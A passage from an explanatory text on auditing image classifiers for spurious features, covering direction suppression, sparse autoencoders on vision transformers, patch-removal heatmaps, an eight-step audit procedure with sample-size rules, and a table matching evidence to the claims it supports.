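where $c_j$ measures how much the direction involves unit $j$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The value of $\alpha$ at which a photograph's logit reaches zero shows how heavily the class relies on the direction. Suppose one unit contributes 8 to the logit and has $c_j = 0.5$, and another contributes −2 and has $c_j = 0$. The logit starts at 6 and reaches zero at $\alpha = 1.5$, where the first contribution has shrunk to 2. A lower threshold means heavier reliance.

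Suppressing the main "church" direction reduced accuracy on churches to near zero and hardly affected the other classes. Suppressing a direction for towers made the classifier worse at recognising petrol pumps, some of which are column-shaped. It had little effect on churches, which the classifier could recognise by other features. But the edit weakens whole units, so it also weakens any other feature that uses them. The side effects were larger on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes share more features.

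*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to every layer of a vision transformer. For one photograph, the method estimates which directions in each layer most affect the logit, and a person then interprets the top three. For a freight car, the directions that contributed to the class represented graffiti, containers and wheels. Switching off one spurious direction in each of seven classes raised the score on Spurious ImageNet from 0.854 to 0.904 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. The repair by Neuhaus's team reached 0.917 but needs all the training photographs of a class, whereas this method found its direction from a single image. The researchers chose classes with known faults, so the result doesn't show how well the method would find unknown ones.

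Transformers can process an image with some patches missing, which is convenient for making heatmaps. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) remove each of the 196 patches in turn and record how far the probability of the correct class falls. Unlike covering a patch with a grey square, this adds no artificial edges that could affect the classifier's output. They then divide the largest fall outside the object's box by the largest fall inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box.

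Three transformers of the same design but with different training had average ratios of 0.35, 0.64 and 0.68 on photographs that all three classified correctly, so an audit of one can't replace an audit of another. "Space bar" and "puck" were among the three worst classes for each of them. This agrees with the other audits, in which workers judged all five units for "space bar" to be spurious and a classifier tested on Spurious ImageNet labelled every photograph in the "puck" set "puck". A high ratio is only a reason to look more closely, because Kang and colleagues found that some came from boxes that missed part of the object, or from objects as small as one patch.

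### A procedure for an audit

An analyst can combine these methods in eight steps. The numbers suit one class and one classifier.

1. Set aside half of the available photographs for testing. A photograph that raised a suspicion can't also confirm it.
2. Look at the 20 photographs with the highest logit for the class, and note anything that recurs besides the object.
3. Split the logit into principal components of the weighted activations. This works for any classifier whose last step is a weighted sum, including the usual vision transformers. If the components mix several things, train a sparse autoencoder instead.
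4. Make a grey-start picture for each component of a robust classifier, and keep the ten with the highest probability for the class. If the classifier in use is an ordinary one or a transformer, make pictures from it as well, with random shifts first and a diffusion model if the result is unreadable.
5. Put each picture next to five photographs and their heatmaps for the same component. On a transformer, removing patches can replace Grad-CAM. Have two people write down separately what they think the feature is.
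6. In 100 photographs of the object with the suspected feature, replace the feature with something ordinary, then replace an equally large area elsewhere. Compare the average falls in the logit of the classifier in use.
7. Collect 100 photographs with the feature and without the object, and 100 similar ones with neither. Choose them all before running the classifier, then count how many in each set get the class label.
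8. If the feature is harmful, repair the classifier and repeat the count on new photographs. Check its accuracy on ordinary photographs too.

An analyst searching a network with 2,048 components needs a rule for when to stop. A reasonable rule is to examine ten components, continue in batches of five, and stop after the first batch that raises no new suspicion. For step 7, the analyst should fix the number of photographs in advance. If none of 100 photographs gets the wrong label, the true rate of mislabelling is probably below 3%. If a rate of 1% would matter, the test needs about 300 photographs.

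The report on the audit should claim no more than the evidence supports:

| Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| A heatmap covers the feeder | "The classifier may use the feeder." |
| A robust classifier's grey-start picture shows a feeder and no bird, and gets a high probability of "hummingbird" | "A feeder alone may trigger the label in the robust classifier, and the classifier in use may have the same fault." |
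| Replacing the feeder lowers the logit by clearly more than replacing other areas | "The feeder raises the hummingbird score in photographs like these." |
| 30 of 100 feeders without birds get the label, against 1 of 100 controls | "A feeder without a bird triggers the label in roughly 20% to 40% of photographs like these." |
| None of 100 feeders without birds gets the label | "A feeder alone triggers the label in fewer than about 3% of photographs like these." |
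| The search reaches its stopping rule with no suspicions | "The audit found no harmful spurious feature in the components it examined." |
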